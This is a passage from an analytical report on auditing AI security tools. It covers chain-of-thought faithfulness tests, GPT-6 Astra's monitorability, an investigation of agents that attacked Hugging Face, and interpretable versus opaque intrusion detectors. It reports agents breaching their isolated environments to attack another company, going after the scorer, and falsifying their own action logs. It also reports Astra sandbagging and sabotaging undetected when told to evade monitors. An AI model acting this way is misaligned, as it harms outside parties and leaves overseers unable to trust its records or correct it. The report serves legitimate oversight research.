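| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

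The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge did not accept that the reasoning relied on his opinion. A model might note the professor's view, work through the problem and give that work as its only reason for agreeing with him. Neither method is a reliable standard, because Young compared them with each other and not with human judgements.

The first two hints are the most relevant to a security operations centre, where an agent may see its own verdict on a similar alert or a note from a senior analyst. An agent can reasonably consider either, but an auditor would want to know whether the hint decided the case. A firm could run its own version of the test by adding to stored alerts a note saying that a senior analyst has already closed them as harmless. It could then count how often the agent changes its verdict and how often its reasoning cites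 the note as a reason.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* challenges the usual interpretation of the test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for mentions of the hint can mislead because a model may mention one that had no influence. This objection has some merit, since any short account of a decision leaves things out, and an omission is different from a false statement. But the omitted factor may be the one that mattered. If an agent closes an alert because of the analyst's note but writes only about port numbers, everything it wrote may be true, and an auditor will still look for the fault in the wrong place.

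Hints are also an artificial kind of influence. Researchers can instead alter the reasoning itself, by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, cited by Young, did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied substantially between tasks. An agent's faithfulness on exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to its faithfulness when it triages alerts.

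Firms also have to decide which text to keep. Young searched separately for mentions of the hint in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt had asked them to select exactly one answer, so many of them may just have answered briefly. Either way, a firm that stores only an agent's final report would lose much of the evidence.

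### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

A model's written reasoning can be useful without being fully faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, often another language model, to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving its user. The monitor can succeed even if the reasoning leaves out many influences, as long as the text contains signs of the relevant misconduct.

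Early results were encouraging. OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. It also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its outputs, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale then in use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this difficulty as reassuring, because a model that cannot easily control what appears in its reasoning should find it harder to hide anything there.

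That reassurance has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. The news site Forkast gives the control scores as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

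OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can hide its intentions when told to, but not that it does so in ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flagging relied partly on reasoning text, as OpenAI's internal monitoring does, some of the decrease could be because misbehaviour was harder to detect rather than less common.

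OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer technical document, six days after publication. The revised text says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls several of OpenAI's claims unjustified, including those about steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI had reported no evidence that Astra does this, but failing to find well-hidden messages is weak evidence that there are none.

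OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. It has also released datasets and code from its monitorability tests, which other developers can use to report comparable figures. A buyer of a security agent could ask for the test results of the exact model it uses, because the change from Sol to Astra shows that an older model's score may be a poor predictor of its successor's.

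### Keeping reasoning away from graders

Much of the scoring in reinforcement learning comes from graders, language models that read transcripts of another model's work. OpenAI tries to keep the model's reasoning out of this scoring. In an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company says it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during training to preserve monitorability.

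Penalizing a model for writing that it plans misconduct can teach it to hide the plan and still carry it out. Suppose a grader gives a low mark whenever an agent writes that it will skip a required check. The agent can improve its mark by doing the check or by skipping it without saying so. Training rewards both changes equally, but the second removes the evidence and leaves the fault in place. Developers can still penalize the action itself if they can detect it. They can also use the reasoning to find faults, as long as they don't train the model to improve a score based on that reasoning.

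OpenAI has not always kept to the practice. It said in the same announcement that it had accidentally shown graders some reasoning while training released models. The company corrected the process and found no clear evidence that the error had reduced monitorability. After discussions with OpenAI staff, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

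Hiding the reasoning from graders removes one reason for a model to write misleading text, but it does not make the text faithful. In Anthropic's experiment, models trained on outcome-based scores learned to exploit hints but almost never mentioned doing so. An auditor should still ask a vendor whether any grader saw the reasoning during training, because if one did, the absence of incriminating text is weaker evidence.

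### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in environments meant to keep them apart. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish from the records what had happened and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

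The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the internal model behind roughly 95% of the agents. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information from the report, though the investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

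The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's own search for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out its limits, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this set, Wijk and colleagues looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

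The messages showed how the agents had organized themselves. About 1,200 agents took part, and one of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Investigators could use the transcripts to trace an instruction from the agent that posted it to the agents that acted on it. When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

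The agents' messages and actions alone would have left their motives unclear, because an agent that looks through private datasets might be searching for the answers to its task or for something else. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer, the program that would grade their work. This was the main motive for about 60%, while 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

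The reasoning also explained why many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They expected the scorer to read those records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the investigators needed information from the company to know this.

Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried. The first finding is fairly secure because the statements appear in the transcripts, but the search result is less certain because an agent might have considered alerting a human without writing it down, or the search might have missed it.

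### Falsified and missing records

The action records were also falsified in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, where the recorded command or output of a tool call was not the real one. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In some cases, the agent exposed the falsification in its later reasoning by writing that the recorded output was not the actual output.

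The agents made little apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. They suggest, as one possibility, that the agents had learned in training to disregard whether scorers might read it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, avoiding such training helped preserve evidence that the action records lacked.

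Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. They also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They never learned why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and OpenAI's own remediation.

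Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the analysis agents but were not confident they would have detected it.

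They also could not run anything like a hint test on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The reasoning suggested that interest in the scorer drove the attack. A proper test would have required rerunning the agents with full information about the scorer to see whether they still attacked.

### Which claims need action logs

Supporters of monitoring argue that reasoning text can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful, a view Young attributes to Baker and colleagues. The Hugging Face transcripts support this view, since no other record contained as much about motive. Critics worry that fluent reasons give a false sense of security, and the hint tests support that concern. Auditors can accept both positions if they treat the text like a witness statement, which can contain valuable information but needs checking.

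How much checking it needs depends on the claim. Suppose the agent that handled the 02:47 alert left a full transcript:

| Claim about the agent | What its reasoning contributes | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| It checked the backup schedule | A statement that it did | The schedule server's log of the request and reply |
| It disconnected only one computer | A plan to do so | The network equipment's log |
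| It treated the night-time start as suspicious | Good evidence, if the text says so | The same alert run again with a daytime start |
| An earlier verdict did not influence it | Very little, if the text does not mention one | Runs with and without the earlier verdict |
| It did not go beyond its permissions | Very little, if the text mentions no violation | Logs from every system it could reach |

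Any claim about what an agent did or did not do needs an action log as evidence. A claim about why it acted also needs the agent's written reasoning and, preferably, a new run with the supposed cause changed. The firm has to keep the model available for such runs after an incident, though it may have good reason to block all other access.

The log should come from a system that the agent cannot alter. In the Hugging Face case, the company reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts matched this date. A transcript produced inside the agent's own environment could not have confirmed the date by itself, particularly when some of the agents had been practising how to falsify such transcripts.

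## Does a security model have to be opaque to be accurate?

Surrogates, feature attributions and an agent's written reasoning help people cope with a model they cannot read. Firms would need them much less if a readable model could detect attacks just as well. Many researchers assume it cannot. Khan and colleagues, for example, refer to an "inherent trade-off" between performance and explainability, and write that self-explaining models perform very poorly on data with many features.

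The claim that a security model must be opaque to be accurate means that, for a given task, the best interpretable model performs worse than the best opaque one. A weak version of this is true by definition. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. In *Trade offs between fairness and interpretability*, Agarwal proves a stronger result within a formal framework, that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. Neither point shows how large the gap is or whether training would find the better model, so a firm still needs to know whether the gap on its own traffic is large enough to matter.

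### What a small gap costs

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 connections a day, of which 100 are attacks. An opaque detector (a neural network or a large collection of decision trees) catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless connections. A readable detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Accuracy |
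|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% | 99.9% |
| Readable | 90 | about 2,000 | 4.3% | 99.8% |
| Never raises an alert | 0 | 0 | – | 99.99% |

The two detectors differ by only a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy, but the readable one misses twice as many attacks and produces nearly 1,000 more alerts a day. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the extra ones take about 83 hours a day, or ten full shifts. The useless detector in the last row has the highest accuracy of the three.

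The gap would justify giving up readability if it were real, but this comparison is also hard to interpret because each detector has its own threshold. Raising the readable detector's threshold would reduce its false alerts and probably make it miss more attacks. A fair test compares how many attacks each detector catches when both have the same false-positive rate, set low enough for analysts to handle the alerts.

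### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim is mainly about structured data, which comes in tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as a person's age or a connection's byte count. She argued that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than much simpler models.

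Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The researchers made larger improvements by interpreting the results, finding false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and reprocessing the data. Their most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful features. Rudin concluded that in projects like this, interpretability improves accuracy instead of reducing it, because people can correct a model they understand.

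Rudin also compared COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, with a three-rule model that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. This shows that a model can be secret without being more accurate than a public one. It is weaker evidence on whether complex learned models beat simple ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin acknowledged, it might be readable if its owner published it. A contest on credit data provides more direct evidence. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models performed equally well, and one of them won a prize.

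Rudin's theoretical argument explains why this might happen often. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, *f*\* the best model and ε a small tolerance. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is nearly as low as the best:

{*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε}.

Because a dataset is finite, many different models may fit it well. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often perform about equally well on the same data despite working very differently, which suggests that this is common. The larger and more varied the set of models that fit well, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Rudin gave this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, but did not claim that every dataset has one.

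Finding the simple model can be difficult. Rudin described the search as choosing the model that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where size might be the number of conditions in a rule list. If λ is 0.01, each extra condition has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Solving such problems exactly can take an enormous amount of computation, although one program found the three-rule model in under a minute. Rudin also conceded that interpretable models need more expert effort, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. She thought the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

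### Applying the argument to intrusion detection

Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but the fields she listed were healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Intrusion detection is different because intrusions are so rare.

If *L* is the share of connections misclassified and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set for the network above includes both detectors as well as the one that never raises an alert. That last model is very simple, but it is useless. The search formula has the same problem. When attacks are 0.01% of the training data, catching every one of them reduces the error by only 0.01 percentage points, so with λ at 0.01 the best-scoring model has no conditions and never raises an alert. Builders can avoid this by giving missed attacks more weight or by measuring error at a fixed false-positive rate.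 The argument may still work with these changes, but a tolerance that matters to analysts is much narrower, so fewer models will qualify and there is less reason to expect a simple one among them.

In security, different algorithms can also score similarly because the test is too easy. When a dataset contains a shortcut, a random forest, a neural network and a three-branch decision tree can all use it to score 99%. This produces a large Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well.

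Several readable models may be accurate for the same task yet work differently. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature, can predict about equally well while showing different patterns. One such detector might give most weight to start time and another to the port. An auditor who reads the first learns exactly what it does, but should be careful about concluding that attackers prefer certain times.

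Jacobs and colleagues, who built the surrogate program Trustee, replied directly to Rudin. They accepted that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable, but called replacing black boxes with inherently readable models "in general impractical" for networking problems. They argued that network data have rich content, and that builders increasingly use trained black boxes to find useful patterns because designing readable models by hand is so laborious.

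This is a plausible account of why people build opaque detectors, but Jacobs and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy a readable one would have lost. Trustee's three-split tree matched every decision of the VPN classifier on the test data, so the neural network had no advantage there over a much simpler model. But the tree was no better at recognising VPN traffic, since both models relied on file headers.

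Rudin's experience with the electrical grid seems to carry over to security, but builders who keep an opaque model can still get some of the benefit of interpretability, as long as its surrogate helps them find the right fault. Beltiukov and colleagues, for example, repaired their password-guessing data by reading surrogate trees of several kinds of model, including opaque ones.

### A linear model against a neural network

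Arp and colleagues compared a simple model with a complex one for finding vulnerable code. The complex model, VulDeePecker, is a published neural network that processes code as a sequence of tokens. As a baseline, they trained a linear support vector machine whose only input is which runs of three tokens appear in the code. They also used AutoSklearn, software that automatically builds a combination of standard models. The dataset had 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of them labelled vulnerable.

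| Model | Parameters | AUC | Vulnerabilities found at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 81.8% |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 96.3% |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 89.4% |

AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen vulnerable piece of code higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages performance over all thresholds, and the three models have almost identical AUCs. At the chosen false-positive rate, however, the neural network missed 182 of every 1,000 vulnerabilities, while the linear model missed 37 with one-eighteenth as many parameters.

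The linear model uses the order of tokens only within each run of three. Arp and colleagues inferred that VulDeePecker was probably not using the longer sequence either, although processing sequences is the main reason to choose that kind of network. They thought a linear baseline would have revealed this to VulDeePecker's developers.

Neither score shows how well the models find vulnerabilities in real software. Some sizes of memory block appeared almost only in code without a vulnerability. For example, 115 of the 116 blocks with a size of 32 were in such code. Arp and colleagues found that the tokens that influenced VulDeePecker most were brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers, many of which were block sizes. Data preparation had also cut each piece of code to 50 tokens and replaced the actual numbers with placeholders, so in some cases nobody could have told from what remained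 whether the data would fit into the block. The linear model may have been better at exploiting these artefacts.

It is also debatable whether a linear model with 66,000 weights is interpretable. A person could list the weights behind one verdict but could not review all 66,000, and a weight on a sequence such as a bracket, a comma and a placeholder explains little. The experiment is good evidence that added complexity can fail to help, but weaker evidence about interpretability.

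In a second comparison, Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, the detector that learns what normal traffic looks like from 115 features, against a rule that anyone can read. The rule uses only the number of packets in a ten-second window. It treats a count as normal if it lies between *Q*₁ − 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) and *Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁), where a quarter of the counts in clean traffic are below *Q*₁ and a quarter are above *Q*₃. On a recording of the Mirai botnet, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%.

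Mirai was easy to detect in the recording by counting packets, because all the harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began. Arp and colleagues concluded that the test could not justify Kitsune's complexity. They did not suggest that counting packets would detect Mirai on a real network, where the attack would be a tiny part of the traffic.

### The choice of measure and the people reading the model

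The dependence on the measure also occurs outside security. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained seven kinds of model on two public-policy tasks, predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in a US county would sell for at least $645,000. In both tasks, the best opaque model was only about 0.01 more accurate than the best interpretable one.

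They then assumed that officials could act on only a quarter of the cases, and measured what share of the highest-scored quarter were correct. For the students, the best opaque and interpretable models tied at 0.77. For the houses, the opaque model scored 0.85 and the best interpretable ones 0.78. If assessors inspected 1,000 houses from that quarter, about 70 more of them would be expensive with the opaque model. A security team with a fixed number of analysts can also act on only some cases, and would miss such a difference if it looked only at accuracy.

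Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 336 people who worked in education or property, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. On average, people did no better with a decision tree or linear model than with a black box, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many who saw a tree diagram named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

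This is a useful warning against assuming that publishing a tree is enough. But participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, and everyone, including those with the black box, received a list of the model's most important features. Some also misunderstood the question about the most important feature. An auditor checking a model for shortcuts has more time, and she needs to follow a suspicious rule to its consequences, which the study did not test.

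### Recent comparisons on traffic records

Additive models are among the most promising readable models for tables. Their form is

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₃(*x*₃, *x*₄) + …,

so a person can plot each term and see how it changes the score. The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees.

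Purely additive models cannot capture the way features act together. In the earlier SHAP example, the port and byte count reinforced each other and gave a score of 0.90. A purely additive model that matched the scores with one or neither feature would give only 0.70 with both, below the alert threshold of 0.80. Adding a term for the pair fixes this, and people can still plot that term, but terms that combine five or six features are much harder to plot. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose performance where such high-order interactions dominate, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

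On network traffic, the best opaque models are often older ones. *CyberRoBERTa* compared XGBoost with a model based on the design of language models, using the same 57 traffic features. XGBoost separated attacks from normal traffic slightly better, with an AUC of 0.9956 against 0.9948. *Hybrid AI Intrusion Detection* likewise found XGBoost competitive with deep networks and at least 70 times faster per record. These results are evidence against using a deep network for tabular traffic data, but they don't show whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and transparency, because a large collection of boosted trees is not readable either.

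Direct comparisons with readable models have mixed results. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of model on CIC-IDS-2017, and tree models had the highest F1, at 99.4%. *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a readable linear model, "struggles" on drone traffic. One kind of readable model can be wrong for the data, so a vendor who has tried only logistic regression has not shown that an opaque model is necessary.

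*Multi-Granular Discretization for Interpretable Generalization in Precise Cyberattack Identification* (2025) maintains that transparent models have disproved the trade-off between transparency and accuracy on structured data, and reports that a rule-based method caught every previously unseen attack in one dataset. The result is impressive if the method also raised few false alarms, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. Even then, a result on one dataset could not disprove the trade-off for others.

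The choice of dataset can matter far more than the choice of model. In *Hybrid AI Intrusion Detection*, XGBoost classified 77.3% of records correctly on one standard dataset and 96.9% on another. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that a good overall score can be badly misleading. When they tested tree ensembles on families of attack missing from the training data, the detection rate fell to zero even with a weighted F1 above 0.998. In a replay of 703,000 flows, AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86, yet at the fixed threshold the detector caught only 8% of attacks. A difference of half a point between a readable model and an opaque one is therefore very weak evidence of which would protect a network better.

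### Raw bytes, code, images and text

Most of the evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and transparency comes from tabular datasets, where someone has already turned the raw data into meaningful features. Without that step, even a simple model can be unreadable, as the rule about byte 49 in the VPN classifier's surrogate tree shows.

Bouke and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that boosted trees and random forests do best on tables of flows, while deep learning adds value for sequences and raw packets. This fits the reason for using deep networks, which is that they construct their own features. But the evidence is second-hand, and Arp and colleagues' experiment on code shows that a sequence model may not use the sequence, so deep learning's advantage has to be measured for each task.

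Rudin herself treated images as a harder case because a small set of pixels is not a useful explanation. She proposed building a different kind of interpretability into the network. One such network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical head or throat, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was adapted from. A security product could similarly compare a suspicious login page with known phishing pages. An analyst could see which logo or form had matched, but would still depend on a learned measure of similarity that people cannot interpret.

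A short decision tree cannot process an email until something has turned the words into features. A language model could answer specific questions, such as whether the email asks for a password or threatens a deadline, and a readable list of rules could then combine the answers. An analyst could check each answer against the email and trace how the rules reached the decision, but could not see how the model reached its answers. If the model answered a question wrongly, the rules would still use that answer.

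### Combining readable and opaque models

Fu and colleagues' IDSForge uses a neural network to write rules and then runs only the rules. It works as follows:

1. The network trains on harmless traffic, grouped by the server that receives it.
2. For each connection, it produces a range for every feature it considers useful. A connection with an average packet length of 512 bytes and 14 packets sent might yield the rule that 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets are normal.
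3. A compiler merges overlapping rules into a smaller set that accepts exactly the same traffic, and translates them for Suricata.
4. Suricata flags any connection that matches no rule. The explanation is the list of conditions that the connection violated in the nearest rule.

IDSForge's explanations always match its decisions, because both use the same rules. Fu and colleagues found that rules extracted from a finished detector gave different results from the detector on up to 7.17% of connections. They report an F1 of at least 98.79% for IDSForge on six public datasets, similar to detectors trained on labelled attacks. This suggests that readable rules need not reduce accuracy much on such data, though CIC-IDS-2017 is one of the six and the developers ran the tests themselves.

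IDSForge produced 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS-2017. An analyst can easily read the few conditions behind one alert, but nobody will review the whole set, so IDSForge provides much better decision transparency than model transparency. The conditions explain only why a connection was unusual. When analysts mark too many alerts as false, the system retrains and rewrites its rules to accept that traffic. If an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, the new rules may let it through. An auditor could still find the rule responsible if the firm kept every version of the rules.

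A firm can also keep its opaque detector and require each alert to pass a readable check. For the two detectors in the first example, one can calculate the best and worst results without knowing how much their decisions overlap.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque detector alone | 95 | about 1,000 |
| Readable detector alone | 90 | about 2,000 |
| Alert only if both agree | 85 to 90 | 0 to about 1,000 |
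| Alert if either one does | 95 to 100 | about 2,000 to 3,000 |

Requiring the detectors to agree misses between five and ten more attacks than using the opaque detector alone. It might remove nearly all the false alerts or hardly any, depending on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Two models trained on the same data may well rely on the same shortcut, in which case requiring agreement would remove few false alerts. A check that uses separate evidence, such as the firm's backup schedule, is more likely to catch the detector's mistakes.

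Every alert that passes the check has a readable condition behind it, which the affected employee can dispute. The check cannot show why the opaque detector gave a missed attack a low score. It can also suppress a correct alert, so the firm should log the alerts that the check blocks and let an auditor sample them.

The firm could miss fewer attacks by applying the check only to automatic actions. Analysts would still see all the opaque detector's alerts, including the 95 real attacks, but software could disconnect a computer only if the alert also passed the readable check. Fewer people would have their computers disconnected because of a score that nobody can explain, though the analysts' workload would not fall.

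### Asking vendors for the comparison

Rudin proposed a rule that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule suits security better because nobody has to decide in advance how much detection to give up for an interpretable model.

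A buyer can ask for the same comparison without waiting for a law. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, moving gradually through additive models to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. It cites an older finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In security, the attacks that only a complex model catches could include those a firm most needs to catch, so the vendor should report how many attacks each model catches at a realistic false-positive rate, by type of attack.

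All the models in the comparison should use the same data, split by date and checked for shortcuts. The vendor should also put real effort into the readable models, since a neglected baseline makes any product look necessary. That effort takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. This is a disadvantage for a vendor who retrains whenever attacks change.

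## Does transparency help attackers?

A vendor that builds a readable detector may still refuse to publish it because attackers could read it too. Vendors can object to releasing training data, model files or detailed explanations for the same reason. The objection is partly right, but how much attackers gain depends on what the vendor discloses, who receives it, and whether the detector would still work if attackers understood it.

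### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic reply to this objection comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if an enemy steals it. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later restated this idea as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding a design can make attackers' work harder if the firm has also taken every other good precaution. But they object to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and, in security researchers' long experience, tends to make systems weaker. One reason is that outsiders who would have reported a flaw never get the chance to find it.

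Secrecy can be a useful extra layer for one detector and the whole defence for another. Suppose the 02:47 detector weighs start time together with the destination and the amount of data sent. Keeping the weights secret makes a botnet operator guess how to avoid an alert, but the detector may still catch him if he learns them. If the detector separates attacks from harmless traffic by start time alone, an operator who happens to upload in the morning will evade it without knowing anything about the model. The thousand Heartbleed attacks that Jacobs and colleagues' detector missed differed from the ones it caught in how the tool closed its connections, and a real attacker could have made that change by accident.

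Secrecy can also hide a flaw from defenders for longer than from attackers. Bellovin and Bush (2002) warn in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that in extreme cases attackers know about a problem long before most defenders do.

Schneier (2002) points out in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* that Kerckhoffs's principle requires security not to depend on keeping the design secret, but doesn't require anyone to publish the design. He argues that publication is worthwhile when experts are willing to examine the design and other defenders can learn from it. Research detectors and datasets often meet both conditions. For example, Engelen and colleagues could find the broken flows in CIC-IDS-2017 because its builders had published the raw traffic, and other researchers could then use the corrections. If a small vendor published its product's design, it might attract no researchers,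 and attackers could be the only people who study it carefully.

### Why a learned detector has no key

Cryptography is an unusually favourable case for openness because, as Schneier explains, its mathematics lets designers compress all the necessary secrets into a key. Airline security, by contrast, has dozens of secrets, such as screening procedures and the design of the cockpit door, and nobody can compress them into one. On a computer network, Schneier considered an intrusion detection system's exact settings more sensitive than its location, and its location more sensitive than its brand.

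*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives two conditions that a legitimate secret should generally meet. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Adding a fixed secret number *r* to every output, so that the system returns *f*(*x*) + *r*, fails the second condition because anyone who knows *f*(*x*) can subtract it to obtain *r*. Fresh randomness for every query is acceptable because there is no lasting secret to extract.

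In the 02:47 detector, neither the model *f* nor the threshold *t* works like an encryption key. The firm can change *t* in seconds, but anyone who can see which connections the system blocks can estimate it. Lowering *t* from 0.80 to 0.70 would flag more harmless connections, whereas a new encryption key works as well as the old one. Replacing *f* requires training and testing a new model, which may well miss the same attacks if it is trained on the same data.

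Some researchers have tried to protect classifiers by using a secret key to transform each input before classification. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) and *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) both assume that attackers may know the algorithm but not the key. In the 2020 design, replacing the key requires retraining the model. The 2018 paper warns that an attacker who sees the transformed input can easily discover the key. Relying on a secret key is better than relying on a secret algorithm, but the keys in these designs are harder to replace or protect than ordinary encryption keys.

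A 2019 case shows that keeping a detector's design secret gives it only limited protection. The security firm Skylight Cyber found that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network, often classified malware as harmless when strings from a harmless program were appended to it. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in the vendor's internal tests. Secrecy had also hidden the flaw from customers, who could not have known that even unskilled attackers might get past the product.

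The vendor, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal. It said it had added controls against tampering, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. It later asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the fix, as it reported in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019).

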